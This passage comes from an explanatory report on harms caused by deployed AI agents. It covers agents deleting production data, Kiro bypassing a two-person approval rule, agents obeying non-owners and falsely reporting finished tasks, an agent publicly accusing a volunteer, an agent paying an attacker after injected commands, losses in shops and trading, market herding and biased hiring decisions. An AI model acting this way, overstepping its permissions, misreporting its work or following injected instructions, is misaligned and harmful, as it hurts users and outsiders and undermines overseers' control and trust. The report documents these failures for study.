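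This kind of mistake can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company's September assessment, which also covered a fourth incident, found that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

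The Replit incident is the exception. According to the founder, the agent had clear instructions not to change anything, so a better label on the database might not have helped.

A wrong belief does little damage if the agent lacks the access to act on it. PocketOS's agent was working in staging but found a token that also worked in production. The developer of the personal website had given the agent full access to the live database. The agent that deleted the 48,000 files had a written instruction to leave the originals alone, but it could write to the original folders as well as the copies.

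None of these agents had to wait for a person before the destructive step, so nobody was in a position to catch the error, and the size of the loss depended on the backups. PocketOS's regular backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, and the 48,000 files were on the same computer as their Git history. The personal website fared better because usable copies existed elsewhere. In the Swedish case, the production company's failed backup also made the loss worse, although TV4 says a person caused the deletion.

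### Agents of Chaos

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents and watched them for two weeks in early 2026, rather than starting after something had gone wrong, as news reports usually do. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. All six used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory.

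Each agent had its own virtual machine, separate from the researchers' personal computers. It also had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line, and it could rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers, and wrote eleven case studies.

Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, fell for someone impersonating an owner, ran destructive commands and got stuck in loops that used up computing resources. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents, and some disclosed sensitive information. In one case, an agent trying to keep something confidential had no tool set up for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. Like the PocketOS agent, it responded to a small obstacle far more drastically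 than the problem required.

In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they had not. For example, one said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The agents in the deletion cases admitted the damage when they noticed it or when someone asked, but the false reports suggest that users can't count on an agent to report accurately.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to help fake the sender of an email, rejected an attempt at manipulation and recognised that a message broadcast to them broke their rules.

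The researchers describe the study as exploratory. They were looking for weaknesses, which a single example can establish, so the eleven case studies don't measure how often agents fail. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, which made some failures easier to produce than in a more careful set-up.

The study also provides limited evidence about autonomy, because people started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software bugs. The agents rarely used the features that would have let them work alone, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act independently. This did not change after the researchers upgraded the software. The results therefore apply best to agents that take requests from several people, some of whom have no right to give them orders.

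### What incident records can show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for product names, tags and words in titles, and checked the results against the original news reports. This left 695 incidents in which an agent failed in its dealings with people. The researchers sorted these into 12 types of failure and separated cases where a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) from those where the agent took the lead (high autonomy).

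All 12 types occurred at both levels, but what people could do about a failure differed. A journalist whose chatbot declared its love for him could close the window, while the Replit founder learned of the deletion only after it was over. In another 2025 case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug when it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

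The types describe what went wrong between the agent and the person, so deletions appear under several of them:

- No timely intervention: the Cursor agent deleted a production database in about nine seconds.
- Limited visibility: a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing, until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.
- Failed intervention: an OpenClaw agent went on deleting a Gmail inbox after repeated commands to stop.
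- No effective repair: Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed.

The most common type, which appeared in 261 incidents, was the boundary violation, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for or understood. In one incident, a volunteer rejected an OpenClaw coding agent's contribution because AI had written it. The agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

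The study defines an agent broadly. Its 695 incidents include voice assistants and companion chatbots, and 453 were classed as low-autonomy. Even the 242 high-autonomy incidents include a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The sorting seems fairly dependable, since two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely. But the incident summaries can leave out later developments. The summary for the Cursor agent describes the deletion of a database and its backups but omits that Railway recovered the data.

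The collections are also incomplete. In a sample of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. The researchers' search also missed relevant records. They checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the remaining records are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones in the two collections.

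Even a complete list of public incidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody records how many tasks agents carry out. For example, a list of 188 incidents would mean one failure in about 5,300 tasks if agents had done a million comparable tasks, but one in 5.3 million if they had done a billion.

The number of known cases also depends heavily on who looks for them and who reports them. A vendor that sells protection against agents has a reason to search thoroughly and count generously, whereas a company that has restored its files has little reason to tell anyone. If the list grew to 376 the next year, the cause could be more dangerous agents, more people using them or more journalists writing about them.

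Comparisons within a list have the same weakness, because the figures reflect what people reported. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from them. For example, boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy, but this doesn't show that autonomy has no effect on them. The collections also leave out databases that people delete by mistake without any AI, so they can't show whether agents are worse than people.

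### AI failures or access-control failures

The people involved disagree about who or what caused these events. Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, and Railway for issuing broad tokens, not requiring confirmation and storing backups the way it did. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. Cooper called the incident a case of a "rogue customer AI" that had a token allowing everything, although Railway changed its own system within days.

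Many commenters blamed Crane instead. Baba Aissa (2026) used their verdict as a headline, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). The Daily WTF criticised Railway's tokens in *Empty Pockets*, but also asked why PocketOS had stored one in its code. Reddit users similarly criticised the developer who lost 48,000 files and had no remote copy.

There is a good case for treating these incidents as ordinary failures of access control. If PocketOS's token had worked only in staging, the agent could not have deleted the production volume. A faulty script with the same token could have done the same damage. The argument may also apply to the Kiro outage, since a hurried engineer might have used the same elevated access to skip the second approval.

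However, a script runs only the commands somebody wrote, so it would not have responded to a login problem by searching unrelated files for a token and deleting a disk. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift. Access rules that are adequate for scripts and trained staff may therefore be too loose for an agent. For example, a forgotten token in an old file is a bigger risk when an agent on the same machine may search for it.

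Wang, Zhu and colleagues emphasise how an organisation sets up an agent, because the same model doing the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between human checks. This explains why the damage varied so much, but the model also matters. An agent that had the same token but checked which environment the volume belonged to would probably have stopped. Crane had tried to get that kind of care by paying for what he considered the best model on the market and giving it written safety rules, but neither limited what the token could delete.

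## Wrong trades, payments and purchases

A backup can restore a deleted database, but not a payment. Agents already shop, haggle, run small businesses and trade shares for their users. When one of them loses money, the cause may be any of the following:

- The trade is erroneous: it has the wrong asset, size, direction or recipient. For example, the agent buys 400 shares when its user asked for 40.
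- The trade is unauthorised: it falls outside the user's limits. The agent may find the right product at a fair price and still spend $1,200 when the user allowed $1,000.
- The order is sound but loses money. The agent buys the right 40 shares within the limit, and the price falls the next day.

Checks on each order can catch an erroneous trade, and payment software can block an unauthorised one. Neither prevents losses from a sound order, because the user chose to take that risk. Some losses are hard to classify. For example, an agent might stay within its budget but pay far too much for the right product. It has made no clerical error and exceeded no limit, but few users would call the purchase sound.

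Profit figures don't separate these causes. Trading contests such as Nof1.ai's Alpha Arena rank models by how much money they make. If six models traded at random, each with an even chance of making a profit, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did.

### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy 40 shares in Northfield, an invented company, for at most $1,000.

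| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | Can the user still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user states the goal and the limit | The user forgets to mention the limit | Yes |
| Decision | The agent chooses a share, a direction and an amount | It picks a company with a similar name, or sells instead of buying | Yes, if someone reviews the plan |
| Order | A tool call sends the order to a broker | An extra zero makes it 400 shares, or a retry sends it twice | Only until the order finds a seller |
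| Execution | The exchange matches the order with a seller | The total comes to more than $1,000 | Rarely: exchanges cancel only clear errors |
| Settlement | Shares and money change hands, in the US normally one business day later | The price has already fallen | No, the user has to sell the shares again |

For shares, execution matters more than settlement, because the seller expects to be paid once the order executes, whatever the law says about mistaken contracts. An order for a popular share can execute in a fraction of a second. A customer can dispute a card payment for weeks afterwards, but a bank transfer to the wrong account may come back only if the recipient cooperates.

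An erroneous trade isn't always expensive. If the agent buys 400 Northfield shares instead of 40, at $25 each, and the user sells the extra 360 a minute later at $24.80, the mistake costs $72 plus fees. If nobody notices until the price has fallen by 5%, it costs $450. If the price rises, the user makes money. The loss is harder to contain when the erroneous orders are large enough to move the price.

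### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital made wrong trades. The software followed fixed rules that programmers had written. It had no language model and made no plans, so it was not an AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

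In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked.

In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The trades also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

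Knight's staff had chances to intervene, but this did not help. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but it did not mark these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened, senior employees saw the unwanted shares piling up. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

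Knight broke the SEC's 2010 market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight did not compare the orders leaving its program with those going in. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop any orders. Knight also lacked adequate procedures for installing code and responding to incidents. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

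The case shows that an automated system can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong with it, but not how often AI agents make such errors. An agent that trades through a US broker benefits from the broker's checks, but these might not catch a customer's mistake. For example, an order for 400 Northfield shares instead of 40 would look normal to the broker.

### Agents that bargain

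Shoppers are more likely to lose money through a bad price than through a runaway program. A shopping agent may have to negotiate the price with the seller's agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such negotiations in *The Automated but Risky Game* with nine language models, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

The agents bargained over 50 real products from a set of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The researchers told buyers to get the lowest price and reject any deal above their budget, and told sellers not to go below cost. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

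| Model | Exceeded the budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

A purchase above the budget is unauthorised even if the price is fair. No buyer exceeded its budget when that budget was at least the retail price. At the lowest budget, no deal could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have walked away. The percentages therefore depend on how often the researchers set this impossible task, and shoppers with realistic budgets would probably see fewer violations. Even o3, the best negotiator overall, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini.

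When their budget was 20% above the retail price, buyers using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, although the instructions said to do so only if necessary. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Telling an agent its spending limit can therefore raise the price it pays. A limit set in the payment software need not be visible to the agent.

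Zhu and colleagues also measured the cost of having the weaker agent. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, a weaker buyer paid 1–2% more and a weaker seller received 7–14% less. The researchers describe this as lost earnings, but the figures are sale prices, so the seller's profit would fall by a larger share. For example, a seller who pays $800 for a product and sells it for $900 instead of $1,000 receives 10% less but loses half the profit. The comparison covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was already out of date.

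Newer models agree to fewer deals that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to run 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer had private information about demand, and the two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did.

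Capability was a poorer predictor of which side got the better deal. When models bargained against themselves, buyers received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen model was also the weakest seller against other companies' top models. The instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt stated how costly delay was to each side, and these settings explained 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in how the gains were split.

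Liang and Xu contrast this with Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' real belongings. The more capable agents sold items for more and bought them for less. The two results are compatible because Project Deal compared models from one company. Among OpenAI's models, Liang and Xu also found that a weaker buyer did slightly worse than a stronger one against the same seller, getting 35.2% of the gains instead of 37.9%.

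Opening offers are also closely tied to the final price. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models bargain against themselves 100 times. The correlation between the first and final prices was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the idea that agents anchor on the first number they see, though a correlation doesn't prove it.

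All three experiments were simulations, and Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approvals and cost checks that companies normally use. The results therefore describe how models bargain without outside controls.

### Agents that run a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work.

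The shop lost money in several ways. For a time the agent directed customers' payments to the wrong recipient, an account it had invented. It took orders for metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Futurism, citing the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, reported that a sale of tungsten cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17% in one day. Customers also talked the agent into discounts and free products. It agreed that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers, and said it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed within days.

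Some of the agent's mistakes were missed chances to profit, which would not appear as losses in the shop's accounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The company had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each product, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most useful changes. But the model, tools and instructions all changed, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

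Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, another agent running on the same model, to make it more disciplined, but this helped less than expected. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

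In the second phase, the agent still could not pay for its purchases without a person, so the results don't show how it would have done with its own bank card.

Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try to outwit the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the shop lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, though the headline of the newspaper article it cites puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars". The newspaper ended the trial after three weeks, according to Wilkins in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. The loss shows how the agent coped with customers who were trying to exploit it. An ordinary shop would have fewer such customers, but probably still some.

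Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses, with mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the first two weeks of a café in Stockholm. Four months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of an Andon shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Two weeks is too short to judge a café, and many new shops with human managers lose money too. A fair test would separate the agent's mistakes from bad luck and a poor location.

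### Cryptocurrency transfers

An AI agent's errors with cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are hard to undo because no bank handles the payments, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains. A bank can stop a transfer, freeze an account and often reverse a mistake.

To send cryptocurrency, an agent signs the transfer with a private key, a secret code that controls the funds, and sends it to a network of computers. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the funds exist, but they cannot detect whether the amount was a mistake. Once enough of them accept the transfer, they all add it to their copies of a shared ledger, the blockchain. No single computer can then remove it. The sender can get the money back only if the recipient signs a new transfer, and the sender may know the recipient only as a string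 of letters and digits.

However, exchanges can sometimes block cryptocurrency they hold for customers, and the issuers of some stablecoins, which track the value of ordinary currencies, can freeze funds. These controls help only if the money reaches a company that is able and willing to act before the recipient moves it.

Marino and Juels cite press coverage of an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone $100 in the cryptocurrency SOL but accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. No spending limit stopped the payment. The $450,000 is a market value, and the recipient may not have been able to sell the tokens for that much. Marino and Juels also say the transfer raised the price of SOL by 32%, which is implausible because SOL is one of the largest cryptocurrencies and the sum is tiny by comparison.

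Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in the cryptocurrency ether after the attacker inserted commands into its instructions. The payment was unauthorised, but its signature was valid, so the network would have treated it like any other.

Agents can also publish smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and send money themselves. In most cases nobody, including its creator, can change or delete a contract once it is published. A faulty contract could therefore keep sending money to the wrong place even after its owner has found the mistake.

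### Trading agents and other traders

Agents also trade shares for ordinary investors. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. They rated 15 academic designs for such agents on their ability to anticipate a crash, react to it quickly, limit losses and recover afterwards.

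No design could stop trading without waiting for the language model, and one, TradingAgents, took about four minutes to reach a decision. Seven designs had published code. None of that code enforced a maximum position or an automatic stop-loss outside the model, and one release lacked the risk controls that its paper described. However, none of the seven could send an order to a broker. Anyone using them for real trading would have to add that connection and could add limits at the same time. Commercial products may already have such limits.

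Wang and Saxena then tested how an agent's orders affect other traders. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares under different conditions. When the prompt included an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

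The researchers put simulated agents that made these choices into a market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought 80 shares per second for every dollar the price was below $100.

This rate shows why the speed of selling matters. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second, the price has to fall by about $2.50 before the other traders buy that many. The simulated fall was 2.6%. Four hundred agents holding 120,000 shares between them can all sell within four minutes, or 500 shares per second, which implies a fall of about $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, presumably because each agent sold everything at once and the orders bunched together.

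| Average deepest fall in price, 400 agents | False report | Sale of 120,000 shares by an outsider | Larger sell-off by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Each sale by an agent lowered the price for the next sale. After the false report, investors with agents ended up 5.2% worse off on average than if they had kept their shares, even though no agent had bought the wrong share or exceeded a limit. An order that looks reasonable for one investor can still do damage when hundreds of others place it too.

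The same effect can make a safety measure harmful. Halting any agent that had lost 3% kept the agents from deepening the outsiders' sell-offs. But when an agent's shares were sold automatically at the same threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents over the threshold. A rule outside the model that froze new orders after a sudden drop worked better after the false report, reducing the fall from 9.6% to 1.1%.

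### Do similar models trade alike?

The simulated crashes depend on many agents making the same choice at about the same time, and there is some evidence that they would. All three models usually sold in response to the false report, and mixing them in one market did not prevent the crash. Wang and Saxena also cite research in which eight language models' share-price predictions moved together, and a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

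By a standard formula, *n* forecasters are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones if their errors are equally large and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. For ten forecasters to be worth 1.4, as in that last figure, the correlation has to be about 0.68. Consulting several models may therefore protect an investor much less than the number of models suggests.

But the models differed in some ways. Luna never traded on price changes alone, Gemini sometimes bought after a fall, and DeepSeek often sold after losing money. Their responses to false reports from the past also varied. Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about two of these reports, usually to wait for confirmation, while the other two models sold in at least 90% of theirs. The bargaining experiments found similar differences between companies' models.

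Timing also affected how often the market crashed. When the simulated agents made decisions at intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of every run, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Giving the agents different investment styles or splitting their orders also raised the number needed for a crash, but neither change ruled out a crash.

People can react the same way. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's value in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena compared markets with agents to markets without them, so their experiment can't show whether agents are worse than the human investors they might replace. Their market also had only one stock, which was thinly traded. Crashing a market five times as deep took about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same stock and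 follow the same model's decisions.

The Bank of England has warned that agents could cause a market meltdown, and Democrats in the US House of Representatives have asked the SEC about herding. Neither is evidence that agents already trade alike. Brokers' order records would be better evidence because they could show how often agent accounts sell the same share within the same few minutes, and whether human customers do so less often.

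## Biased decisions carried out by agents

Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of jobs, credit, medical care or other goods. Most early tests of bias in language models checked for offensive or stereotyped wording instead. A chatbot that always describes engineers as men repeats a stereotype, but an agent with the same association may reject a woman who applies for an engineering job, and she will probably never learn why.

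Suppose a company has an agent that fills its vacancies. Bias can affect what the agent does at several points:

- Search: the agent looks for "recent graduates" in a database, so older candidates never appear in the results.
- Choice of tool: it books a call with one applicant and sends another an automated test.
- Requests for information: it asks some applicants to prove their qualifications and takes others at their word.
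- Decision: it invites one of two equally qualified applicants to an interview and rejects the other.

A recruiter who reads only the final shortlist would not notice that an agent's search for candidates was unfair. Unfair screening already carries legal risk. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued a company that supplies screening software.

### Fair wording and unequal decisions

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "masking" for cases where an agent's wording is even-handed but its decisions are unequal. A company that tests its agent by reading what it writes may miss these unequal decisions.

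In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on 70 requests, such as applications for loans, visas and jobs. They varied the age, gender and background of the person making each request. When the models had to answer yes or no, both favoured women, younger people and African Americans. Once the researchers had removed words that revealed who the person was, the models' summaries of the same requests showed hardly any bias apart from some differences by age, so testing only the summaries would have missed most of the problem.

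The evidence from hiring is stronger. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models as screening agents on CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In otherwise bare prompts, these instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models.

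The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps persisted after the researchers cut every phrase about diversity from Meta's description. If a company screened 5,000 applicants from each group, an 11-point gap would give the favoured group 550 more interviews.

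Asking the three commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender and found none. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 CVs for which it changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. A company that checked its agent by reading these explanations would have missed the bias.

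Deleting names from CVs may not prevent racial bias. When researchers removed names but added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. This preference could partly reflect other qualities of a college, such as prestige, but a correction built to remove race from the model's calculations reduced this gap as well, which suggests that race contributed to it.

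That correction works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about each of two groups and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race or gender. While the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. If the two averages were 2 and 6, every activation would move to 4. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general-knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the method requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't apply it without the developer's help.

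The screening agent in these experiments could only recommend for or against an interview. It had no tools, and its prompts usually lacked a job description, which a real recruiter would always have.

### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure decisions instead of wording. They invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, then made six versions of each. The versions differ only in the name, which people would associate with a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

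In hiring, the models decided whether each applicant should advance and rated quality from 0 to 100. In lending, they approved or refused each loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. In medical triage, they decided whether to escalate each case and rated its urgency from 1 to 5.

Four models made 7,909 decisions between them in June and August 2026. Three were Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers used five versions of the prompt, four of which were supposed to represent increasing agency:

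- decide directly
- reason step by step before deciding
- simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer
- decide with the option of requesting one more piece of information

The fifth was a control. It was as long as the prompt for step-by-step reasoning but did not ask for any.

#### The correction

A model may give the same applicant 70 points on one run and 74 on the next. To find out whether names affect scores, researchers have to compare the differences between groups with this random variation. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups by the average difference between two runs on an identical profile. They interpreted the result, about 2.4, as a substantial disparity.

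This was a mistake, because six random numbers spread further apart than two. If you roll two dice, the results differ by 1.94 on average. If you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by 4.12 on average, although the dice are the same. For numbers that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected range is 1.128*σ* for two and 2.534*σ* for six. The ratio is

2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

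If two runs differ by 4 points on average, six groups will spread over about 9 points, or 2.25 times as much, even when names have no effect. The original 2.4 is 1.07 times that ratio, which is almost exactly what chance would produce.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model ignores names and approves 10% of applicants at random. Two versions of a profile will get different decisions 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The chance that six versions don't all get the same decision is 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Anyone who attributed these differences to names would wrongly conclude that names changed the outcome for almost half of all applicants.

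The remedy is to compare the six groups with six random results instead of two. Under the faulty method, 32 of 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt appeared to show disparity. Ten still did under the corrected method. Morla and colleagues attribute these ten to the model giving nearly identical answers every time, which meant the calculation divided by almost zero.

#### What remained

The researchers also used a test that can detect a small but consistent difference. They shuffled the six names within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the group averages were as far apart as in the real data. After correcting for multiple tests, they found an effect in four of 34 combinations. All four were in hiring, two with Sonnet, one with Fable and one with Llama.

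The effect was small. The highest and lowest groups differed by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100, and the standard deviation of the effect across all six groups was 16% to 31% of the standard deviation between repeated runs. In all four cases, names associated with white men got the lowest scores. Researchers usually use this method to look for the opposite pattern. The method comes from a 2003 study of whether employers prefer applicants called Emily and Greg to those called Lakisha and Jamal.

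In one of the four, the difference also affected who advanced. Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the white men and 64.6% of the Black women. The ratio of these rates is 0.77, and US regulators start to suspect discrimination below 0.80. But each group had only 24 profiles, which Sonnet assessed twice, so the difference is seven decisions out of 48.

The direction of the bias is less certain than it looks. White men came last in both halves of the hiring profiles. If names made no difference, the chance of the same group coming last in both halves would be 1 in 6. Morla and colleagues give 1 in 36, which would be right only if they had predicted beforehand which group would come last. Black men came last in the comparison with the study's largest gap, 4.54 points, though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

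Karvonen and Marks found preferences in a similar direction, as did Huijzer and Chen, so the pattern may be real for some models and prompts, but it isn't universal. Morla and colleagues cite research in which names associated with Black women received the worst advice, and Huijzer and Chen cite a study in which GPT-4 rated the CVs of African Americans and Moroccans lower. An employer can't assume that its agent disadvantages a particular group, or that the next model will treat groups as the current one does.

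#### More agency, no clear increase

The researchers' theory predicts that each added layer of agency makes disparities larger, but disparities generally did not grow from one prompt to the next. The one clear exception was Llama's lending decisions, where the spread relative to chance rose from 0.88 in the simulated debate to 2.40 when the model could request information. Even there, no group consistently came out ahead. In hiring, Haiku asked for more information about 16.7% of Black women and 10.0% of white men, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

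However, none of the prompts turned the model into an agent. Each decision was a single call, and the debate took place inside that call. The option to request information ran no tool and returned nothing, so the model had to decide anyway. The benchmark therefore can't show how bias changes when an agent searches, reads the results and acts on them. It also didn't store the model's reasoning, so it can't show masking directly.

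The sample was large enough to reliably detect large effects but not moderate ones. In hiring, the test had a 98% chance of detecting a shift 0.8 times the size of the random variation, but only a 66% chance of detecting one 0.5 times that size. Haiku's lending results are weak evidence about close decisions, because it approved 93.8% of the borderline loans regardless of the name. The benchmark also can't isolate the effect of race, because names suggest social class too, and some of the models that rated the names associated the Hispanic ones with foreign birth.

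### Agents with an assigned identity

Companies often give an agent a role, and a personal agent may have access to its user's age, gender or religion. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested whether such details affect how well an agent works. They told three models to take on one of 23 identities, such as a Christian, a farmer or a person from Africa, and then gave them unrelated tasks. The agents tidied a simulated house, shopped, played cards, ran commands on a computer and queried databases. Several of these tasks took many steps, unlike the hiring tests.

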